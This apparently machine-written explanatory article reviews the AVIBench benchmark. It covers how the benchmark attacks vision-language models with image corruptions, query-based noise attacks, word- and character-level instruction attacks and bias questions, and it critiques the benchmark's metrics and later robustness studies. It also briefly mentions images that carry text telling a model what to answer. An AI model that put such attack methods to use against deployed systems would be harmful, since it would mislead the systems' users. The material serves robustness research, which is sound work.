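# AVIBench: testing vision-language models with altered images, altered wording and biased questions

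## What is AVIBench and how was it built?

AVIBench is a benchmark for vision-language models, AI systems that take an image and text and answer in text. It measures how well they answer when someone damages the image, rewords the instruction or asks a question that invites a prejudiced reply. The name comes from "adversarial visual instruction", the paper's term for an image-and-text input designed to make a model answer wrongly, unsafely or with prejudice.

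*AVIBench* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) presented the first version of the benchmark in March 2024, with about 260,000 test items. The final version followed in December 2024 and was renamed B-AVIBench, with the B standing for "black-box". *B-AVIBench* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports 316,000 items and appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025. The increase came from the text attacks, which rose from 33,000 to 89,100. Both versions report the same scores, including those for the text attacks.

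Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xi'an Jiaotong University and Osaka University built AVIBench, so descriptions that credit the Shanghai laboratory alone are wrong. Hao Zhang, the first author, was a doctoral student at Xi'an Jiaotong and listed both the university and the Shanghai laboratory as affiliations. The first version had six other authors, four from the Shanghai laboratory, one from Xi'an Jiaotong and one from Osaka. The journal article added an eighth author, Nanning Zheng.

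### Vision-language models and attacks on them

A typical vision-language model has three parts, as described in *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of numerical vectors, called visual tokens. A connecting module, or projector, converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. A large language model then uses the converted tokens and the user's text to produce the answer. Recent models still follow this plan, according to *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs* (2026).

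Developers usually reuse an existing vision encoder. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that such encoders inherit the weaknesses of the image systems they come from. Noise crafted to fool an ordinary image classifier can therefore also mislead a vision-language model's encoder, which passes the error on to the language model.

An adversarial input, in the standard sense, is an ordinary input plus a small change that an attacker has chosen because it makes the model fail. Jain and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. Let F be the model, X the original input, Y the correct answer and δ the change. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

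maximise L(F(X + δ), Y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer, and ε is a budget that keeps the change small, often too small for a person to notice. For an image, δ is a set of pixel changes. For text, it is a set of altered or replaced words.

How an attacker can search for δ depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the outputs. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) places gray-box attacks between these two. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the training data or of the raw scores that the model assigns to possible outputs.

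Zhang and colleagues wanted one set of methods that would work on any vision-language model, including those that a company offers only over the internet, so they used methods that need only the model's text answer. This ruled out most existing attacks. White-box attacks need access to the model's internals. Many query-based attacks, commonly called black-box, need the probabilities behind an answer, which commercial services may not provide. Other attacks develop the harmful change on a substitute model and then transfer it to the target, but the researchers saw no substitute that would suit all the models they wanted to test. They also objected that earlier attacks were often designed for a single task, such as writing captions.

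### The base data

AVIBench starts from 2,550 pairs of an image and an instruction, each with a reference answer. Most come from Tiny LVLM-eHub, a small test set that Shao, Lei and colleagues assembled in *TinyLVLM-eHub* (2023) by sampling 42 existing datasets, taking about 50 examples from nearly every one. Four of those researchers also worked on AVIBench. The AVIBench team dropped the portion on planning household tasks for a robot and added 400 images from other datasets.

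The pairs cover five abilities:

- Visual perception (450 pairs): classifying images, counting objects and identifying which objects are present.
- Visual knowledge acquisition (950 pairs): reading printed text, extracting particular fields from a document and writing captions.
- Visual reasoning (750 pairs): answering questions that require some inference, including science questions with a picture.
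- Visual commonsense (250 pairs): questions about the usual colour, shape or material of things.
- Object hallucination (150 pairs): yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image, which catch models that report things that are not there.

Most tasks use accuracy, the share of correct answers. Field extraction uses the F1 score, which penalises both missed fields and wrong ones. Captioning uses CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles captions written by people. One dialogue dataset uses mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the model ranks the correct reply closer to the top.

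The supplement to the first version links these criteria to LVLM-eHub, the larger predecessor of Tiny LVLM-eHub, which grades answers by matching words against the reference. Shao and colleagues found that word matching agreed with human grading 86.3 percent of the time on average across 12 models, compared with 88.9 percent when ChatGPT did the grading. Word matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, and it can accept an answer that lists every option. A change to the input that only alters how a model phrases a correct answer may therefore look like a successful attack.

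### From 2,550 pairs to 316,000 items

AVIBench has four families of inputs. Three are altered versions of the base pairs, and the fourth, the content-bias questions, was built from new images. The authors count four types of image attack (corruption plus three decision-based methods), ten types of text attack and nine types of content-bias question.

| Family | Types | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Image corruptions | Standard distortions such as noise, blur, fog and compression | 145,350 |
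| Decision-based image attacks | PAR, Boundary, SurFree | about 26,736 |
| Text attacks | TextBugger, DeepWordBug, Pruthi, BertAttack, TextFooler, PWWS, StressTest, CheckList, Input-reduction, semantic rewording | 89,100 |
| Content-bias questions | Harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, violence, culture, race, gender | 55,000 |

The corruption count is the product of 2,550 images, 19 distortions and three levels of severity. Decision-based attacks query a model repeatedly to find a small image change that makes its answer fail. AVIBench applied them to 2,350 images, leaving out the captioning task, and counted only the attacks that succeeded. Three methods on 2,350 images can yield at most 7,050 successes against one model, so the figure of 26,736 evidently pools several models. Unlike the corruptions, each of these items was found by searching against a particular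 model, so another model may answer it correctly.

For the text attacks, AVIBench alters only the part of the instruction that all questions in a task share. It excludes tasks with no shared part, including the commonsense questions. In the first version, this left 1,100 images, each with three wordings of the instruction and ten attack methods, for a total of 33,000 items.

The content-bias questions are yes/no questions about unaltered images that the authors collected from the internet. Some ask whether the image shows a kind of unsafe content, or whether it shows a wedding or a funeral. Others ask for a judgement of a person's character based on skin colour, or of whether an occupation suits men or women better. Of the 55,000 items, 12,000 concern unsafe content, 8,000 culture, 15,000 race and 20,000 gender. They use only 3,300 images, because the authors had GPT-3.5 reword every question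 nine times and paired many of the images with more than one question. Including the base data, the whole benchmark uses fewer than 6,000 images. The total of 316,000 counts variations, so it overstates the amount of independent evidence.

AVIBench also uses the word "adversarial" more broadly than usual. Zhang and colleagues define adversarial visual instructions as inputs that adversaries craft on purpose "to induce incorrect, unsafe, and harmful behavior". They write a single formula for all of them, in which changes to the image and the text affect the model's score, but they add that its optimisation step has no practical meaning for corruptions or content-bias questions. A corruption such as fog is the same whichever model receives the image, and a content-bias question does not modify an earlier input. These two families make up 63 percent of the items, and nobody optimised them against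 any model. They are useful tests of ordinary reliability and prejudice, but a good score on them is weak evidence of how a model would fare against a determined attacker.

### The models

The team tested 14 open models, whose weights anyone can download, all from 2023 or early 2024. The smallest are MoE-LLaVA, BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo-V2, whose language models have about 2 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Ten have language models of about 7 billion parameters: InstructBLIP, LLaMA-Adapter V2, LLaVA, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, mPLUG-Owl, PandaGPT, VPGTrans, InternLM-XComposer and ShareGPT4V. Otter is the largest, at 9 billion. The team chose versions of similar size to make the comparison fairer.

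The 14 models share many components. Seven use the language model Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, and three more use LLaMA itself. Nine take their vision encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match images with captions. In 12 of the 14, the developers froze the vision encoder, so training the combined model did not change it. The models differ far more in the number of parameters their developers trained. MiniGPT-4's developers trained only a connecting layer of 3.1 million parameters, while ShareGPT4V's trained 7.5 billion, including the vision encoder.

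The last two models on the list, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision, are proprietary and received only the content-bias questions. The paper attributes this to "limited and restricted" access, which is plausible because the decision-based attacks allow up to 1,500 queries per image, or about 3.5 million for 2,350 images. Still, a main reason for choosing attacks that need only text answers was to cover closed models, and the benchmark never tried those attacks on one. Its results on damaged images and altered wording cover only small open models.

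### How the scores work

For corruptions and text attacks the authors report the average score drop rate, or ASDR. It is the average share of its original score that a model loses:

ASDR = (1/M) × Σ [(score before − score after) / score before]

where M is the number of cases in the average. If a model's accuracy on a task falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the drop rate is 0.25. A negative value means that the model did better after the change. Taken literally, item by item, the formula fails whenever the model had already answered wrongly, because it would then divide by zero, so the averages presumably run over whole datasets or tasks. The measure is also relative. A model that falls from 0.20 to 0.15 has the same drop rate as one that falls from 0.80 to 0.60, although the second still answers four times as many questions correctly.

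Decision-based attacks have a different measure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacked items on which the attack drives the model's score to zero. For a question with one right answer, that means a wrong answer. For field extraction, the F1 score must reach zero, so the model has to get every field wrong. All three decision-based methods have the same ASR for a given model because they all start by adding random noise until the answer fails, and differ only in how they reduce the noise afterwards.

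The average Euclidean distance (AED) measures how much noise is left. For each successful attack, the distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences between the original and attacked images. AED is the average of these distances. The smaller it is, the less likely people are to notice the change. The authors resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels before measuring so that distances are comparable between models.

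To rank the models, the authors converted these measures into four robustness scores, on which higher is better:

- Image corruptions: 1 minus the average ASDR.
- Decision-based image attacks: 1 minus the average ASR.
- Text attacks: 1 minus the average ASDR.
- Content-bias questions: average accuracy, meaning the share of answers that match the ones the authors counted as correct.

AVIBench sets any negative average ASDR to zero, so no model can score above 1. The content-bias score does not compare performance before and after an alteration. All four scores run from 0 to 1, but the same value means different things on different scores. A corruption score of 0.5 means that a model lost half of its original performance, while a model that answered the yes/no content-bias questions at random would score about 0.5.

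## How well do open models cope with altered images?

On average, the 14 open models lost about a tenth of their score when Zhang and colleagues applied standard distortions to the images. They did much worse when the researchers could keep adding noise until a model got the answer wrong. Those attacks succeeded about half the time.

### Standard distortions

AVIBench applied 19 distortions from a test suite for image classifiers, each at severity levels 1, 3 and 5 out of five. Elastic distortion, which stretches small regions of the image, lowered the models' scores most, by 18 percent of the original. Glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels, lowered them by 17 percent. Shot noise, which resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, and defocus blur each lowered them by 16 percent. Frost, saturation, fog and brightness reduced scores by between 0 and 2 percent. mPLUG-Owl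 had the largest average loss of any model, at 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large training sets may explain the small losses, but they did not test this.

The loss differs greatly between tasks. The supplement to the paper's first version gives each model's corruption score for each of the five abilities. Averaging these scores over the 14 models gives a loss of 32 percent on visual knowledge acquisition, which includes reading printed text and writing captions. The average loss is 15 percent on perception, 8 percent on reasoning, 3 percent on object hallucination and 1 percent on visual commonsense. A user who wants a model to read a blurred document should therefore expect a much larger loss than the overall average.

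The 1 percent loss on commonsense questions may have little to do with how well the models process altered images, because a language model can often guess the answer without the picture, such as that a banana is yellow. AVIBench did not test the models without images, so its results cannot show how often this happened.

### Attacks that keep adding noise

The decision-based attacks work in two stages. The attacker first adds random noise to an image until the model's answer scores zero, then shrinks the change while checking that the answer still fails. PAR does this by removing noise patch by patch. AVIBench uses PAR alone, PAR followed by Boundary, and PAR followed by SurFree. Boundary makes random moves towards the original image, while SurFree uses the geometry of the border between failing and non-failing images to find better directions.

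The mean attack success rate was 50 percent. MiniGPT-4 was the most vulnerable model at 91 percent, followed by mPLUG-Owl at 81 percent. OpenFlamingo-V2 was the least vulnerable at 14 percent. Among the abilities tested, attacks succeeded most often against perception and reasoning, both at 57 percent, and least often against commonsense, at 40 percent.

The three methods have the same ASR, but they differ greatly in how far they shrink the distortion. On perception tasks, the mean distance from the original image was 24.6 with PAR alone, 10.9 after Boundary and 2.1 after SurFree. The size of these distances suggests that pixel values run from 0 to 1. If so, dividing each distance by about 388, the square root of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, gives the typical change per value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, these changes are about 16, 7 and 1.4 steps, and most people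 would struggle to see the smallest.

Since the first stage uses random noise, the ASR measures how well a model tolerates noise. Gaussian noise is also one of the 19 corruptions, where it lowered the models' scores by only 15 percent. One reason this drop is smaller than the ASR is that the corruption test fixes the noise in advance, while the attacker gets up to 100 tries on each image and stops as soon as the model fails. The corruption test also lets gains offset losses, because a model's average improves when noise turns a wrong answer into a right one.

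Zhang and colleagues do not state a fixed limit on how much a successful attack may distort an image. On the hallucination questions, the successful PAR attacks on PandaGPT had a mean distance of 81.9, or about 54 steps per pixel value by the same conversion. Noise that strong is easy to see, but it counts as much towards the ASR as an invisible change. A standard adversarial test would set a limit in advance and report how often the attack succeeded within it.

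Some distances are also suspiciously small. On the hallucination questions, the attacks on MiniGPT-4 succeeded every time, with a mean distance of 0.21 after PAR and 0.00 after SurFree, which means the SurFree images were practically identical to the originals. MiniGPT-4 may be extremely fragile, its answers may vary from one query to the next, or the successes may include questions it had already answered wrongly before the attack. Sending each model the unaltered image many times would help tell these explanations apart.

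### What the rankings measure

The two image tests rank the models very differently. On both scores, higher is better.

| Model | Corruption score | Decision-based score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Otter | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| OpenFlamingo-V2 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| PandaGPT | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| InternLM-XComposer | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| MoE-LLaVA | 0.88 | 0.72 |
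| LLaVA | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| VPGTrans | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-Adapter V2 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| ShareGPT4V | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.83 | 0.19 |

MiniGPT-4 and Otter tie for first place on corruptions, but MiniGPT-4 comes last on decision-based attacks and Otter comes twelfth. Their corruption scores are therefore not enough to call either model robust to altered images.

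The average score drop rate (ASDR) can favour a weak model. In an invented example, two models each answer 100 questions with four options per question. Model A gets 80 right with clean images and 60 right with damaged ones, so its ASDR is 20/80, or 25 percent, and its robustness score is 0.75. Model B cannot use images, so it guesses and gets 25 right both times. Its ASDR is zero and its robustness score is 1.00, yet Model A answers more than twice as many questions correctly with damaged images.

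Something similar may have happened with PandaGPT, which has the best corruption score of all 14 models on visual knowledge acquisition, 0.84. InstructBLIP's score is only 0.72. But when Shao and colleagues tested the models on reading text and extracting fields from documents, PandaGPT averaged 2.7 percent and InstructBLIP averaged 57.0 percent. If they kept 84 and 72 percent of that performance on corrupted images, PandaGPT would average about 2 percent and InstructBLIP about 41 percent. The comparison is rough because the two studies do not use exactly the same tasks, but InstructBLIP would still be the better choice for reading a damaged document.

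Low original scores also make the ASDR noisy. In Shao and colleagues' tests, MiniGPT-4 got 6 percent on one set of 50 science questions. That is three right answers, so one more lucky guess would raise its score by a third.

PandaGPT scored zero on eight of the 14 text-reading and extraction datasets that Shao and colleagues used, and ASDR can't be calculated from an original score of zero. Zhang and colleagues leave LLaVA and MoE-LLaVA out of the hallucination results for attacks because both models scored zero before the attack. But the supplement gives them corruption scores of 1.00 and 0.94 on the same ability, which should require an original score above zero. Shao and colleagues found that LLaVA answered 47 percent of these questions correctly. The parts of the benchmark evidently did not all use the same original scores.

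A model that ignores the image will also look robust, because changing the image cannot change its answer. This may explain why attacks on OpenFlamingo-V2 succeeded only 1 percent of the time on the hallucination questions. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the model answered "yes" to 96 to 98 percent of these questions and was right about half the time, as expected of a model that says "yes" whatever the picture shows. But this explanation is unproven. Otter said "yes" almost as often, yet attacks on it succeeded 33 percent of the time.

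### Do better or differently built models resist attacks?

Zhang and colleagues checked whether models with higher original scores are also more robust. The correlation was 0.51 for decision-based attacks, 0.42 for the content-bias questions, and weaker for corruptions and text attacks. At 0.51, original scores account for about 26 percent of the variation in robustness. With 14 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.82, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

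The correlations for single abilities vary much more. In the supplement, the correlation for decision-based attacks is 0.99 on perception, 0.87 on knowledge acquisition and 0.64 on commonsense, but strongly negative on hallucination. The perception figure is so high that the two scores may partly measure the same thing. They would if questions a model had already answered wrongly counted as successful attacks, because a model with a low original score would then automatically have a high ASR.

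The researchers also compared models by number of trained parameters, connecting module, amount of training data and underlying language model. They report that models with more trained parameters did worse on corrupted images. But the group with the fewest trained parameters contains only MiniGPT-4, and the group with the most contains only ShareGPT4V. These two models also differ in vision encoder, image resolution and training data, any of which could explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that they could not strictly control such differences and say the analysis offers "insights and conjectures".

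AVIBench suggests that training the vision encoder improves robustness to text attacks and decision-based attacks, but the evidence is very weak. The suggestion is based on ShareGPT4V, which scores 0.59 on decision-based attacks, compared with an average of 0.52 for LLaVA, InternLM-XComposer and LLaVA-1.5. However, LLaVA-1.5, the closest of the three to ShareGPT4V in design, scores 0.58. On text attacks it scores 0.73, slightly above ShareGPT4V's 0.72. The developers of mPLUG-Owl also trained its vision encoder, yet the model came second to last on decision-based attacks.

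Grouping by language model has a similar problem. The six models in the Vicuna group range from 0.09 to 0.58 on decision-based attacks, so readers can learn little about Vicuna from their average. To find out what causes robustness, researchers would need to train several versions of one model, changing a single feature at a time.

### Newer open models and the value of the image

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026), a larger study of corruptions, tested 11 newer open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It used 42 distortions at three severities and seven simple changes such as flipping the image, for 133 settings in all. The models answered questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on the image, and MMMU-Pro, which contains university-level reasoning questions. The main results cover nine of the models and leave out two versions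 that reason at length before answering.

Newer models are still vulnerable to altered images. As in AVIBench, distortions that move or resample parts of the image did the most harm, and changes in brightness did little. Mild glass blur lowered the nine models' average MMBench score by about 8 points, from 88 on clean images, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. The largest drop was 34 points, for Molmo2-8B under the strongest upsampling distortion.

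How badly an image was visibly distorted did not reliably predict how hard it was for the models. Glass blur lowered the Qwen3-VL family's scores by 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at medium and 4.1 at high. Saxena and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity comes from the way vision encoders divide an image into patches, but they did not test this. AVIBench's published averages combine three severity levels, so they cannot show such reversals.

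The study also offers a way to deal with models that barely use the image. Its authors ran every model without images and defined visual gain as

visual gain = accuracy with the clean image − accuracy without the image

They then divided the points lost to a corruption by the visual gain. A result of 100 percent means that the corruption wiped out all the benefit of having an image. The smallest Qwen model shows how much this matters:

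| Qwen3-VL-4B | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with clean image | 88.4 | 31.5 |
| Accuracy without image | 40.2 | 24.4 |
| Visual gain | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Largest drop | 26.3 | 7.4 |
| Drop as share of clean score | 30% | 23% |
| Drop as share of visual gain | 55% | 104% |

Relative to its clean score, the model copes slightly better on MMMU-Pro. But its 7.4-point drop there is 104 percent of the visual gain, so it did no better with the damaged image than with no image. Saxena and colleagues call such corruptions "truly adversarial", which seems too strong because, on the 532 MMMU-Pro questions they used, the difference between 104 and 100 percent is one or two answers. The ratio is unstable when the visual gain is small, as the ASDR is when the original score is small.

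The reasoning versions again show that a larger loss does not necessarily mean a worse model. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2 percent with clean images and lost at most 9.0 points. Its reasoning version lost up to 23.1 points but started at 50.0 percent, so both scored about 26 or 27 percent at worst.

AVIBench would benefit from the same correction. This would require only one extra run of each model, without images, and would show whether OpenFlamingo-V2 and MiniGPT-4 score high because they interpret images well or because they make little use of them.

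### Newer proprietary models

*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, August 2026) tested three proprietary models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four open ones on altered images. It applied blur, rotation, cropping and reduced contrast, each at four levels, and used multiple-choice questions in chemistry and mathematics. It did not include decision-based attacks.

On the easier chemistry set, GPT-4.1 fell from 85.1 to 80.3 percent, a relative loss of about 6 percent. Gemini fell from 58.0 to 53.5 percent, and Claude from 58.5 to 43.6 percent, a relative loss of about 26 percent. Two open models lost less, with Qwen2.5-VL-72B falling from 87.2 to 84.2 percent and InternVL2.5-8B from 85.1 to 84.0 percent. On mathematics, GPT-4.1 lost about 2 points, while Gemini rose from 32.0 to 34.5 percent.

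There are good reasons to doubt the figures for Claude and Gemini. On the harder chemistry set, Claude scored 0 percent with clean images, so its relative loss is undefined. When the researchers cropped the images from one side, its average score rose to 13.6 percent. It is hard to see why cropping a diagram would help a model that could not answer any question with the whole diagram. Rehman and Shafique argue that the zero is not an implementation error, partly because repeated runs gave the same result. But they used the same prompts and answer-reading code each time, so a fault in either would have affected every run.

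Gemini's scores are just as strange when compared with earlier results. BRUCE takes its harder chemistry questions from *mmJEE-Eval*, a benchmark built on an Indian university entrance exam, and its mathematics questions from MathVista. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025) reported that the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.6 percent on the full *mmJEE-Eval*, and they list its MathVista score as 81.2 percent. In BRUCE, the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 6.5 percent on a subset of *mmJEE-Eval* and 32.0 percent on a subset of MathVista. A subset can be harder than the full benchmark, but differences this large point to a problem in the test set-up.

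The samples also appear to be small. BRUCE's clean scores on the harder chemistry set are consistent with a total of 46 questions, in which case 6.5 percent would be three right answers. The GPT-4.1 results are at least plausible and suggest modest losses from ordinary damage, but they are not enough to establish how proprietary models in general compare with open ones.

### Why a new model needs a new attack

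Anyone can reuse AVIBench's corrupted images to test a new model, but the decision-based images are less useful. The attacker shrank each change until it was just enough to make one model fail, so another model may answer the same image correctly without being any more robust.

A fair test must therefore run the attack again on the new model. Researchers who need only the attack success rate can stop after the first stage, which takes at most 100 queries per image instead of 1,500. They should also set a distortion limit in advance and check how often the model's answers change when it is given the same image again.

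In 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues reported in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* that transfer attacks, which AVIBench left out, work across different vision-language models.

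## How much does altered wording change the answers?

When Zhang and colleagues applied ten text attacks to the instructions, the 14 open models lost 38 percent of their score on average, compared with about a tenth for 19 ordinary image distortions. The loss was 67 percent for one method of replacing words but only 4 percent for rewording that kept the instruction intelligible, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when an ordinary user phrases a request differently.

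### The four levels of attack

Seven of the ten methods come from PromptBench, a benchmark for text-only language models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) described it in a paper they later renamed *PromptRobust*. They took methods designed to alter individual test questions and used them on the instruction that goes with every question, to imitate the mistakes and habits of real users. *PromptBench* (2023) is now the name of a software library that includes the same attacks. The AVIBench team added Pruthi, PWWS and Input-reduction.

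The methods work at four levels:

- **Character level:** TextBugger, DeepWordBug and Pruthi introduce spelling errors. AVIBench lets Pruthi misspell at most two words per instruction.
- **Word level:** BertAttack, TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms or with other words that fit the context.
- **Sentence level:** StressTest and CheckList add irrelevant material, while Input-reduction deletes words, starting with the least important.
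- **Semantic level:** This method rewords the whole instruction to imitate speakers of other languages. Zhu and colleagues wrote prompts in six languages, including Arabic and Korean, and translated them into English. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this step.

AVIBench alters only wording that many items share, so the question about the picture often stays the same. In one multiple-choice task, for example, the attacks change only the request to pick the best of the listed options. For each task, the attacker looks for one altered wording that lowers the total score over all the images. This takes less computation than attacking every question separately, but it produces few independent attacks. If every 50 images share an instruction, as the make-up of the base data suggests, the 33,000 text items in the first version contain only about 660 attacked instructions.

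According to the first version, GPT-3.5 wrote nine alternatives to each instruction, and Zhang and colleagues attacked the best three among the original and these nine. The journal article does not mention this selection or explain why it reports more text items. Its scores are the same as the first version's, so they presumably come from the smaller set.

### Losses by method and model

The table compares AVIBench's average score drop rates (ASDR) with the losses that Zhu and colleagues measured on text-only language models.

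| Level | Method | Vision-language models (AVIBench) | Language models (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | TextFooler | 67% | 31% |
| Word | PWWS | 65% | not tested |
| Character | Pruthi | 46% | not tested |
| Word | BertAttack | 42% | 33% |
| Sentence | Input-reduction | 38% | not tested |
| Character | DeepWordBug | 37% | 17% |
| Sentence | CheckList | 30% | 12% |
| Character | TextBugger | 26% | 21% |
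| Sentence | StressTest | 25% | 11% |
| Semantic | Rewording | 4% | 22% |

The vision-language models lost more under six of the seven shared methods, but the two studies used different tasks and models, and losses vary widely between models. Zhu and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B lost 69 percent of its score on average and GPT-4 lost 8 percent, although they attacked GPT-4 only with prompts developed against ChatGPT. Seven of AVIBench's 14 models use a version of Vicuna, so its results may exaggerate how sensitive stronger models are.

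LLaVA-1.5 lost the least, at 27 percent, followed by ShareGPT4V at 28 percent. OpenFlamingo-V2 lost the most, at 51 percent, and BLIP-2 and MoE-LLaVA each lost 50 percent. These three have the smallest language models in the test, and no other model lost more than 41 percent. Size may explain their larger losses, but each also uses a language model that none of the others uses.

OpenFlamingo-V2 was the most robust model against the decision-based image attacks and the least robust against the text attacks. A model that relies on the text and makes little use of the image would produce this pattern. On the hallucination questions, OpenFlamingo-V2 lost only 16 percent, which is consistent with its answering "yes" to nearly all of them.

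The 4 percent loss from semantic rewording suggests that these models cope well, on average, with a clear instruction in different words. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as robustness to people with different language habits, such as Japanese, Chinese and Korean speakers. That goes too far, because GPT-3.5 imitated those speakers and no real ones took part.

### Misunderstanding or a different answer format

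Part of the loss may come from how the models phrase their answers. If an attack garbles the instruction to choose from a list, the model may still recognise what the picture shows but answer in a full sentence or with a word that is not on the list. AVIBench grades by matching words, so it can mark such a reply as wrong.

The losses for each ability suggest that format is not the only cause. Averaged over the 14 models, the scores in the first version's supplement imply a loss of 45 percent on perception and 41 percent on knowledge acquisition, but only 29 percent on hallucination and 26 percent on reasoning. Most reasoning and hallucination items have their own question, which the attacks do not change. In a task such as captioning, the shared wording can be the entire request, so an attack can hide what the user wants. Guessing may also explain some of the difference, since a model that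 guesses on yes/no questions still gets about half of them right.

The scores of individual models are hard to interpret. InstructBLIP's reasoning score fell by 63 percent and BLIP-2's by only 13 percent, although both models have the same type of vision encoder and connecting module. InstructBLIP may have misunderstood the altered instructions, or it may have answered correctly in a form that the grading did not accept.

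The grading method can greatly change how much wording appears to affect a model's accuracy. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models with 12 phrasings of the same instructions. On a set of science questions, the open model Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the phrasings when it was graded by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. The standard deviation fell to about half a point when a second language model judged the written answers instead. On mathematics problems, carefully written matching rules gave results about as stable as the judge's.

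All 12 phrasings were ordinary paraphrases, so the study cannot show how much of the loss from damaged instructions comes from grading errors. Researchers could find out by rerunning AVIBench's text attacks and having a language model grade the answers. If the scores recovered, the attacks would mainly have changed the format of the answers.

### Whether the attacks keep the meaning

Substituting words in an instruction is a fair test only if the instruction keeps its meaning. Zhu and colleagues checked this with human raters and report that at least 85 percent of them found the attacked prompts acceptable. But a prompt can be acceptable English and still have a different meaning from the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) makes a similar objection to studies that ask people how similar two sentences are, because people may call sentences similar when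 only a few words differ. It recommends asking people directly whether the change preserves the meaning, and gives examples in which TextFooler changed it.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) describes such a test. Crowd workers rated 100 word pairs from each attack without context and another 100 in context. They generally disagreed that the new word preserved the meaning, for every attack and both with and without context. Some attacks used a language model to propose words that fit the sentence, but a word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning.

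Substitutions that keep the meaning can still mislead a model. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked people to write such substitutions, and a substantial number worked. The word-level results therefore still have some value despite the objection, but the 67 and 65 percent losses for TextFooler and PWWS are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues report no human check of their altered instructions.

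The spelling and StressTest results are better evidence of a real weakness. Most people can read an instruction with two misspelled words, but the models' score fell by 46 percent under Pruthi, the spelling attack. StressTest adds irrelevant statements, which a person would ignore, without changing the original wording. LLaVA lost only 7 percent under this attack, while BLIP-2 lost 49 percent. A change of meaning probably doesn't explain these losses, though answer format could explain some of them.

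### Choosing the best phrasings and the worst attacks

Attacking the phrasings that scored best can make the loss look larger than it is. Suppose a model would get 60 percent of answers right with any of ten phrasings. On a sample of 50 images, chance typically shifts a measured score by about 7 points, so the best three phrasings would average about 67 percent. A harmless rewording would bring the score back to about 60 percent, which looks like a relative loss of 11 percent. The exaggeration is probably smaller in practice, because all ten phrasings are tested on the same images and chance therefore affects their scores in similar ways.

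The semantic attack in AVIBench provides a rough check on the effect of selection. It also started from the three selected phrasings but reduced performance by only 4 percent, so selection probably explains only a small part of the 38 percent average drop.

The search for harmful wording is a bigger concern. Zhu and colleagues needed an average of about 100 passes through a dataset to produce one attacked prompt. An attacker who tries many wordings and keeps the one with the lowest score will sometimes pick one that scored low on those images only by chance. Testing the chosen wording on new images would remove this bias, but Zhang and colleagues do not report doing so.

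### Average scores and stable answers

Many answers can change even when the average loss is small. In an invented example, a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. After a rewording, 12 of its right answers become wrong and 9 of its wrong answers become right. It now gets 72 right, so its ASDR is 3/75, or 4 percent, although 21 answers changed between right and wrong. Switches from one wrong answer to another would not affect the score. AVIBench publishes only averages, so readers cannot tell how many answers changed under semantic rewording.

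Hua and colleagues found this pattern even with human grading. Average accuracy was stable, but the answers to all 12 phrasings received the same grade, right or wrong, on only 73 percent of the questions that people graded. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52 percent.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested whether a vision-language model's answer to each question changes when the image or wording is altered. They made 27 altered versions of each image, for instance by shifting, cropping or slightly rotating it, and had a language model write ten paraphrases of each question. They called an item stable if the model gave the same answer every time. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, 67 percent of the items in their main test were stable under paraphrasing, 71 percent under image changes, and 55 percent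 under both.

Some altered images contained added text telling the model what to answer, and rotating an image can change the correct answer to a question about direction. Small sideways shifts are a cleaner test. The researchers shifted each image by up to 16 pixels, and the pixels pushed off one side reappeared on the other.

| Effect of small shifts | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted images with a changed answer | 8% | 7% |
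| Original images with at least one changed answer | 19% | 17% |

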